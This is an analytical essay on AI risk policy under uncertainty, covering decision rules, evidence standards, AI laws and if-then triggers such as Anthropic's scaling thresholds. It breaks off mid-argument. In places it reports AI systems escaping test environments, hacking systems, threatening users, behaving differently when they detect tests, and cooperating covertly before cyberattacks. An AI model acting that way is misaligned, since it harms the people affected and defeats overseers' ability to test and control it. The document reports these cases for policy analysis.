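Nobody has evidence that aliens are on their way, so belief in a landing is zero. Someone who thinks the lack of past landings is weak evidence about the next ten years might assign 10% to evidence against a landing and 90% to ignorance. Plausibility is belief plus ignorance, so here it is 90%. The same person might assign 1% to evidence for AI extinction, 30% to evidence against it and 69% to ignorance, for a plausibility of 70%. An alien landing would then be the more plausible danger, partly because people have spent much more time looking for reasons why AI won't kill everyone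 than for reasons why aliens won't land.

The obvious correction is to treat thousands of years without a landing as strong evidence against one. If that evidence gives 99% support to there being no landing, the plausibility of a landing falls to 1%. But sceptics can apply the same reasoning to AI, which reopens the dispute about reference classes. People still disagree about how much the past counts as evidence, and until they settle that, they can't use plausibility to distinguish the two cases.

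Belief separates AI from alien invasion better than plausibility does. AI models have escaped from test environments and hacked real computer systems, while nobody has found an approaching spaceship. But an escape from a test supports only the early steps of an argument for extinction, and people disagree about how much the later steps add. Officials should therefore look at both numbers and be wary of a high plausibility with no belief behind it, because an advocate could produce an equally alarming figure for almost any danger that nobody has studied. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers", which may motivate more aggressive policy.

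### Ranges of probability

A range of probabilities is often easier to agree on than a single number. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes bounded uncertainty, where people know only that a probability lies between two limits, from pure uncertainty, where they know the possible outcomes but nothing about how likely each one is.

When the range of possible outcomes is known but their probabilities are not, the range alone may settle the decision. Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt it even if nobody can say which end is more likely. Like other break-even calculations, this method fails when the threshold falls inside the range.

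When there are no agreed limits on the probability, one traditional approach treats every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this principle arbitrary, and its results do depend on how the possibilities are listed. It puts the chance of extinction at a half if the list is "extinction" and "no extinction", but at a third if the list is "extinction", "collapse" and "neither".

Some economists deny that pure uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about traffic and strangers, but that this wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds. Similarly, a government that permits a new AI model acts as if the risk were tolerable, without having any information about whether it is.

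Sunstein accepts that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, because officials can usually give at least a rough range of probabilities. He counts AI among the possible exceptions, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that it will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

### Four rules and one table

The decision rules below differ in what officials try to avoid. They are easiest to compare when applied to the same decision. Suppose a government can carry on without new regulations, require safeguards such as certification and containment, or halt the development of more powerful AI. The scores in the table are invented and run from 0, for human extinction, to 100, for all the benefits of AI and no disaster. In the high-risk case, AI kills everyone unless something stops it.

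| Policy | Low risk | Middle risk | High risk | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Safeguards | 90 | 75 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Halt | 60 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

*Maximin* means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. The worst scores are 0, 30 and 50, so a government following maximin would halt. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose example Sunstein quotes, imagines a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets the player shot, and the second pays $50 or gets the player a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the odds would take the second.

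That choice is easy because the player gives up so little. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable only where three conditions hold: nobody can rely on probabilities, the chooser cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner built a precautionary principle on the same conditions. In the table, a halt gives up 40 points if the risk is low. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will care a great deal about those points, so the second condition fails.

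Maximin also ranks the worst outcomes without regard to how much they differ. In one of Sunstein's examples, one option yields either 10 or −5 and another yields either 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first option whether the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor injury or a thousand deaths. Economists have objected that only someone with unlimited aversion to risk would choose this way. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure uncertainty, where no probabilities can be assigned, but allows that it can succeed when people know that the chance of disaster is small. Many sceptics about AI would say they know that the chance of an AI disaster is small.

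*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is the smallest. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available at the same level of risk. If the risk is high, a halt scores best, at 50, so safeguards have a regret of 20 and carrying on has a regret of 50. If the risk is low, carrying on scores best, at 100, and a halt has a regret of 40. Safeguards never have a regret above 20, so they are the minimax regret choice.

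Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as disasters. But the result depends on the scores, which people dispute as much as the probabilities. If safeguards scored less than 10 under high risk because they would almost certainly fail, their regret would exceed 40 and the rule would favour a halt.

The *precautionary principle* has many versions. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes it roughly as a rule against policies with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". It rules out options instead of ranking them. If a score below 20 counts as serious harm, and the high-risk case is likely enough to matter, the principle forbids carrying on and permits the other two policies. If any score below 40 counts, it permits only a halt. A stricter version requires developers to prove that their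 systems are safe before they go ahead, which would amount to a halt until they could do so.

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Applying this rule requires only a rough upper limit on the probability. Someone who is confident that the risk of extinction is under 1% has not shown that governments can ignore it, because extinction is about as bad as a failure can be.

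Sunstein's version for catastrophes, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, starts from maximin and calls for elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks of unknown probability. He then asks officials to weigh, roughly, how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives against how much they would lose by eliminating it. In the table, moving from carrying on to safeguards lowers the score by 10 points if the risk is low and raises the worst score by 30. Moving from safeguards to a halt lowers the low-risk score by another 30 and raises the worst score by only 20 more. That favours safeguards, though someone who thought the last 20 points included billions of lives could reasonably choose a halt. Sunstein says that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases.

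*Robust decision making* is a method for finding a policy that does acceptably well across the whole range of disputed estimates. It is closely associated with RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts test several policies against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which each one fails, and redesign the policies to deal with those failures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a study that used the method to evaluate British state support for nuclear power.

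Suppose the lowest acceptable score is 40. A halt passes, and safeguards fail only when the risk is high. The analysts might then add a halt that the government prepares in advance but uses only if the danger proves serious. If this scored 85, 70 and 45, it would pass at every level of risk. Its largest regret would be 15, lower than that of any policy in the table. The improvement comes from adding a new option, which the other rules don't prompt anyone to do. It also depends on the government noticing the danger in time.

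The rules disagree about the original three policies, and none of them settles the matter alone.

| Rule | What it favours | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Halt | A halt that scores below 30 if the risk is high |
| Minimax regret | Safeguards | Safeguards that score below 10 if the risk is high |
| Precautionary principle, with a limit of 20 | Safeguards or halt | A higher limit, or a halt that could end in catastrophe |
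| Sunstein's version | Safeguards | A much greater value on improving the worst case |
| Robust decision making, with a floor of 40 | Halt, or safeguards with a prepared halt | A different floor, or a danger that appears too late |
| Expected value, if low risk is almost certain | Carry on | A higher probability of middle or high risk |

Carrying on scores best only under expected value, and only for someone with a confident estimate of the risk. People who say that nobody can estimate the risk therefore have trouble using these scores to defend carrying on. They could dispute the scores, for example by arguing that safeguards would subtract far more than 10 points or would do nothing in a crisis.

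### When every option might be catastrophic

The most serious objection to precaution is that it can forbid both action and inaction. Baum (2014) calls this kind of problem a great downside dilemma, in which people either use a technology that might end civilisation or suffer without it. Baum's examples include the first nuclear weapon test, geoengineering against global warming, and AI.

A halt also has dangers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what could follow if governments decide wrongly about a treaty to stop work towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign leads to human extinction, while wrongly signing means giving up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and risking falling behind countries that stay out of the treaty or break it. If a halt in one country left development to a more reckless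 government, the halt might score 0 instead of 50 in the high-risk case. Under maximin, the best choice would then change from a halt to safeguards, and a precautionary principle with a limit of 20 would forbid both carrying on and halting. If safeguards could fail as badly, the principle would forbid every option.

Sunstein has argued that people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarises his explanation, supporters of precaution tend to distrust whatever is new and to feel losses more strongly than missed gains. People can see a death caused by a new technology, but nobody can identify the patient an unbuilt AI system would have cured. This may explain why the principle appeals to people, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about a particular danger.

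Supporters of precaution can answer the objection by comparing the two catastrophes instead of considering only one. They can ask how much evidence there is for each, which again relies on beliefs about how likely each is, and whether people could recover. In the treaty example, a later generation could still obtain most of the benefits lost to a mistaken halt, but nobody could undo extinction. The objection is much stronger against a national halt than against an international one that governments can enforce, because a rival could still build the dangerous system if only one country stopped.

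It is also hard to decide what counts as one choice. Suppose a government will not tolerate a 1% chance of extinction, and each new AI system adds 0.02%. Each system is well below the limit, so the government approves them all, and after 100 systems the total risk is about 2%. Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle would probably permit each release but forbid the series, and that it doesn't specify which officials should judge. Looking for a policy that is robust to both ways of counting doesn't help, because they give opposite answers. Regulators could instead cap the total risk, as they cap some kinds of pollution, but they would need to know how much each system adds.

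Precaution can also use up the resources that other dangers require. Sunstein imagines a society facing a long list of possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. Eliminating even one of the possible catastrophes might leave nothing for the hazards that will almost certainly happen. Harford's worry about neglected risks is similar. Gardiner would consider only "realistic" threats, but as Sunstein points out, dismissing a threat as unrealistic means giving it a low probability. Every one of these rules needs some judgment of probability, or the list of catastrophes would have no end, but none needs a precise number.

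Sunstein still thinks strong precautions are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that governments may take too many precautions as a result.

### Helpful if the risk is low, sufficient if it is high

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They call a policy robust if it remains helpful, or at least harmless, when its main assumptions are wrong.

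Their programme centres on resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They list three groups of "no regret" policies:

- protecting foundations of society that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government
- preparing for specific harms, with early warning systems, incident reporting, defences against known risks and protection for whistleblowers

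Others have tested policies against several scenarios to find robust ones. CFG's *AI Preparedness* identifies 20 options for Europe that perform well in each of five futures, including a US-China arms race, a market dominated by a few companies, and successful diplomacy. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly concludes that good public governance cannot depend on one forecast of AI progress to 2030.

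Robustness tests cover only the futures that someone has chosen to include. *Radical Optionality* argues for building government capacity now so that officials can respond to a broad range of scenarios, but it assumes a real possibility within ten years of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. A critic who rejects that assumption would test the policy against different futures and might find it wasteful. Leaving out a future, as these tests leave out an alien landing, treats its probability as close to zero, so testing for robustness reduces the need for probability estimates but doesn't remove it.

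The most important reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a policy also has to be sufficient if the risk is high. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) makes this case. Its author thinks extinction could be more likely than not, calls other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The author argues that other measures may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

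The term "no regret" can be misleading, because a measure can be well worth adopting and still leave most of the danger in place. Suppose we add a package of resilience measures to the invented scores, at 100, 70 and 5. It would be at least as good as carrying on at every level of risk, so in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense nobody would regret adopting it. But a halt scores 50 if the risk is high, so relying on the package alone would have a regret of 45, which is more than the largest regret for either safeguards or a halt.

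Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that restrictions might not be enough either, and could make things worse. They oppose *nonproliferation*, or limiting how many people and companies can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the methods for building AI are already widely known, that falling costs make limits harder to enforce, and that a few dominant models would give attackers a single point of failure. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would therefore gain a few months at most, which governments should spend strengthening defences.

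The argument for resilience is strong when the threat is misuse by criminals and terrorists. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not the buyer used AI. Better security testing for hospitals and power grids also helps against hackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience has been hard to achieve, because it needs funding, legislation and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government doesn't do well. They also expect a difficult transition for poorly defended systems such as schools and hospitals.

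The argument is weaker against a superintelligence that escapes human control, because resilience includes recovery, which extinction makes impossible. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* contends that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overturn calculations about what AI can't do. Defences designed for human attackers might then fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that blocking a necessary step reduces the risk from one route to disaster but may leave others open. It lists human misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers alongside AI that pursues its own goals. Stronger DNA screening would do little about most of these.

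If robust means harmless when the assumptions are wrong, part of Narayanan and Kapoor's own programme also fails their test. Besides the three groups above, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends promoting competition, releasing AI models openly and spreading authority among several regulators. They acknowledge that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Open releases fail the test because a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas it can reverse a competition policy.

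They also doubt that a compromise would work. Controlling a superintelligence might require a few institutions to control AI, while resisting ordinary misuse might require many people to control it. A halfway policy could do badly at both, in which case it would score lower than the safeguards in the table. This is a fair reason not to assume that the middle option is the safe one, but it applies mainly to measures that concentrate or spread control, and much less to inspections, reporting and research.

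The two camps agree on some measures. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote with three people who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. According to a summary of the article, both sides would keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself, require transparency and independent audits, build governments' capacity to track AI, and prevent AI from improving itself without anyone monitoring it. These measures go further than funding research, and two of them directly restrict what companies and their customers may do.

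Few people on either side would object to more study, so it also belongs on the shared list. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that regulators only have to decide whether the uncertainty about a catastrophic loss of control is large enough to deserve sustained attention, not whether such a loss is likely. But research protects people only if a government can act on the findings.

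Shared measures are the natural place to start because a government can adopt them without deciding which camp is right. They become a poor guide if officials treat them as the most anyone can justify, since the concerned side accepts them only as a beginning. The camps still disagree about what to add. A prepared halt looks attractive on the invented scores because it gives up little if the risk is low. If the risk is high, its value depends on whether the government recognises the danger and acts before AI systems are beyond its control.

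## How much evidence a law should wait for

A government that prepares a halt in advance has to decide what evidence would trigger it. Ordinary laws raise the same problem. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him, correctly, that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. But Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out during the debate that people who want to prevent a catastrophe hope such evidence never exists.

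### Rules that rest on evidence and rules that produce it

That year, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, published a more careful version of Newsom's position. They wrote that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be such a policy.

Bommasani and a larger group developed the argument in 2025. They want officials to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Restricting a chatbot gains little if it only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library. The group also wants governments to produce the missing evidence.

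*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls evidence indispensable but argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Another reason is that some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory.

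Unprecedented harms are the hardest case because they leave no record until they happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Nine successes don't rule out a high failure rate, since a shuttle that failed on 28% of its launches would still have about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row (0.72⁹).

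They also suspect some of the people asking for more evidence. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries have used such demands to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties it did not disclose. Bommasani's larger group listed such ties in 2025 and gave its own warning about tobacco. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument closely, but a company that profits from delay can still be right that a particular rule wouldn't work.

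Casper and colleagues distinguish between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and *process* rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason not to postpone a process rule, because the rule would improve that understanding.

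The two groups largely agree on process rules. Both want companies to disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents, and let independent researchers study models without fear of punishment. They differ more over what governments should be able to require. Bommasani's group asks governments to give companies incentives to test models before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require the tests. Neither group says how strong the evidence must be before a government limits what companies may build.

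A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries. It recommends no policy, and its findings give reasons both to wait and to act early. It found little evidence that current ways of managing AI risk work in practice, which is a reason for caution about writing them into law. It also found that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years.

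Their own report shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It covers research published before December 2025 and concludes that existing systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear way to regain it. By July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments. People stopped those incidents, so they don't contradict the report's conclusion, but a legislator who read it in February would have been poorly prepared for them.

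### Acting in stages

One response to the dilemma is to begin with measures that impose little burden and mainly produce information, then add stronger ones if that information justifies them. Disclosure comes first, followed by outside testing and incident reporting. Limits on what companies may build or release come last, and only when an agreed trigger is met.

Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would produce evidence and can be pursued without assuming that any particular risk is real. Most concern disclosure. Developers would register their most advanced systems with the government and document their intended uses, computing power, security, shutdown procedures and risk assessments. Officials would get the full documents, and the public would get a redacted version. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.

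A duty to record hazards may also change how companies behave. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to record them, because an opponent could use the record in court. This gives an engineer who notices a hazard a reason to keep quiet about it. If the law requires the record and outsiders can examine it, a company does better by dealing with the hazard.

Outside testing matters because companies otherwise judge the safety of their own models. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. But requiring tests does not guarantee good evidence, because models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Officials could therefore place too much confidence in a model that passes.

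Incident reports avoid that problem because they describe what happened outside a test. They are especially valuable for near misses, which a company might otherwise keep to itself. But they are written after the event, so they can provide warning of a larger disaster only if smaller ones come first.

Companies may object that these disclosure requirements are a burden, or that they could lead to stricter rules and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this, and that officials would adopt stricter rules only if the information persuaded them to. This answers the objection to disclosure well, but it is less reassuring about the later rules, since officials can misread alarming test results and pass a bad law.

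By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom each met one, by having a government AI institute.

### What the laws require

Since then, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, companies' voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's AI Act. All three laws determine whom they cover by the amount of computation used to train a model.

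| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
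| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same companies as in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws states a probability of extinction or requires a company to estimate one. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Lawyers can argue about whether a risk is foreseeable, which depends partly on how likely it is. But California can fine a company for filing a report late or breaking its own published framework without a court having to decide how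 dangerous AI is.

The laws mostly cover disclosure and incident reporting. SB 53 makes the largest developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in testing, but doesn't require them to use any. The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the report Bengio chaired, calls it uncertain whether the Act can close the gap between what models can do and the safeguards on them.

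The states have acted without relying on forecasts of extinction. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents that had already happened, including the attack on Hugging Face (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*).

The American laws largely lack the last stage. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their capability thresholds and what they will do on reaching them, but lets the companies choose both. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is close to what Transformer recommended. It argued that governments should make companies keep such commitments, but that nobody yet knew enough to write the details into law.

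### What can serve as a trigger

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that brings a stronger measure into force. AI researchers usually call this an *if-then commitment*. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have a certain protection in place. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer might need safeguards that a determined user could not get past, and security that would stop terrorists from stealing the model.

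Transformer described this approach as "worldview-agnostic". If dangerous capabilities never appear, the strong rules never apply, and companies lose only the time they spend on planning and testing. Passing the law early also saves time later. If a legislature took two years to respond after a capability appeared, and that capability doubled every six months, it would grow 16-fold before the legislature acted.

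The amount of computation used in training is the easiest trigger to apply, because a company knows the figure before it starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold on training computation misses. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, since a mistake only gives some company unnecessary paperwork. A mistake in a rule that halts development would do far more harm, so such a rule needs a better trigger.

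Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a more ambitious trigger, for AI that automates AI research. Such automation could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the difference.

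Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would be a different and probably lower standard, since twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

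The definition is precise, but progress against it is hard to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

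METR also studied the pace of Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. In the policy's example, where the threshold is an 81-fold gain in a year, a speedup of 1.1 would mean an 11-fold gain and 2.9 a gain of nearly 600-fold. An analyst could therefore put Anthropic well below or far above the threshold by choosing a different method.

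### A threshold met by expectation

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it. Anthropic said that it had reached this judgment from its expectations about later models and its "overall rate of progress", not from observations of existing models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

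Relying on expectations has an advantage, because a trigger that waits for observed results could go off too late to affect the decisions it was meant to govern. A benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have done the work and trained the model. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

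The disadvantage is that outsiders can hardly check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Months earlier, Anthropic had written that ruling out that a previous version of the threshold had been crossed required more subjective judgments than it would like.

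It also matters what happens when a trigger is met. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

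Anthropic now commits to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development, systematically check how its models behave, and publish reports that an outside expert reviews if the threshold is met. It recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry, including strong evidence that even a company's own staff could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

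Anthropic remains free to pause, and it has since slowed down. It postponed the main training of its next model by about six weeks, to January, and asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much stronger models help to build their successors. OpenAI and Britain's prime minister followed with their own calls to pace AI, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*. But nobody could have predicted a six-week delay from the threshold, and the public can't rely much on a company that decides its response after the threshold is crossed.

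Governments have also kept their triggers secret. In the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners while officials assessed what it could do, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. By August the White House had a framework for evaluating advanced models but was not making it public, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Secrecy may stop companies from training their models to pass the evaluations, but it also means that voters cannot tell whether officials have ignored a warning.

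### The proposal to use perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories across the industry agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text.

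A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that did come next. Suppose the model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The values of −log₂ *p* are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. This is about the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a score that a laboratory could go below only if it showed that it had safeguards.

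Perplexity has advantages as a legal trigger. It is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and a laboratory can calculate it without asking the model to do anything dangerous. A law that used it would not need a panel of experts to agree on whether a model seemed dangerous.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

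Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which supports that objection. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it, so a laboratory near the limit could leave some kinds of writing out of the training data and score worse on the official sample while losing little that it cared about. An independent tester with a secret sample could make this harder. A secret sample wouldn't help with capabilities that text prediction doesn't measure, so perplexity could be one of several triggers but not the only one.

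### Whether triggers settle the dispute over probability

Triggers appeal to legislators because people who disagree about the odds can agree on a response in advance. Bommasani's group makes this argument for triggers. Someone who thinks a dangerous capability will never appear gives up little by promising to act if it does.

A simple calculation shows how much such an agreement can achieve. Suppose an unnecessary halt would do 1 unit of harm, and failing to halt would do 100 units if AI is dangerous. A halt is then worthwhile once the odds of danger exceed 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. When a trigger goes off, a consistent person multiplies their odds of danger by *k*, which is how many times more likely the trigger is to go off if AI is dangerous than if it is safe.

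| Probability of danger beforehand | Strength of trigger (*k*) needed to justify a halt |
|---|---|
| 10% | None, because a halt is already worthwhile |
| 0.5% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 100 |

If *k* is 100, all three people want a halt once the trigger goes off, although their original estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. If *k* is only 10, the person who started at 0.01% still objects. People who dispute the probability can therefore still agree to halt if the trigger is strong enough.

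The person at 10% objects instead that everyone else wants to wait. A trigger that has not fired should reassure that person only if it would almost certainly have detected the danger. Suppose *k* is 100 and the trigger detects nine dangers in ten. If it has not fired, an estimate of 10% falls to about 1.1%, and a halt is still just worthwhile. If it detects only half of them, the estimate falls to about 5%. Someone with Irving's view of the odds has even less reason to accept a trigger as a substitute for acting now.

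Less harmful measures can be justified by weaker evidence, which is the main argument for acting in stages. A reporting rule might do a ten-thousandth of the harm of an unnecessary halt and remove a hundredth as much of the danger as a halt would. Every value of *k* in the table would then fall by a factor of 100, and all three people could accept the rule immediately, though the one at 0.01% would only just break even. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that earlier thresholds, which are easier to measure, could bring in milder protections.

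Much of the original dispute moves into the choice of threshold. Setting it at exactly double the old rate of AI progress is arbitrary. A worried legislator would prefer 1.5 times and a sceptic might want 3, for the same reasons that they disagreed about extinction. Allowing a company to act on what it expects also makes the law depend on a forecast again. But the new argument is easier to make progress on, because it concerns how fast AI will improve over the next year or two and how often a test misses a dangerous ability. People can check those forecasts and experiment with the tests.

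That advantage disappears if there is no sign of the danger. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them might look the same whether or not it is safe. In that case *k* is 1, and the result changes no one's estimate.

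## Whether a state may restrict people on a contested belief

A trigger determines when a law takes effect, but some of the companies and researchers who must obey the law will still reject the forecast behind it. They might lose money or give up work they value because of a danger they have good reasons to doubt. Such a law can wrong them even if it is expected to do more good than harm.

### The argument from legitimacy

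In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that officials who act on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Set out in steps, the argument is:

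1. A law may restrict people only for reasons that reasonable citizens could accept.
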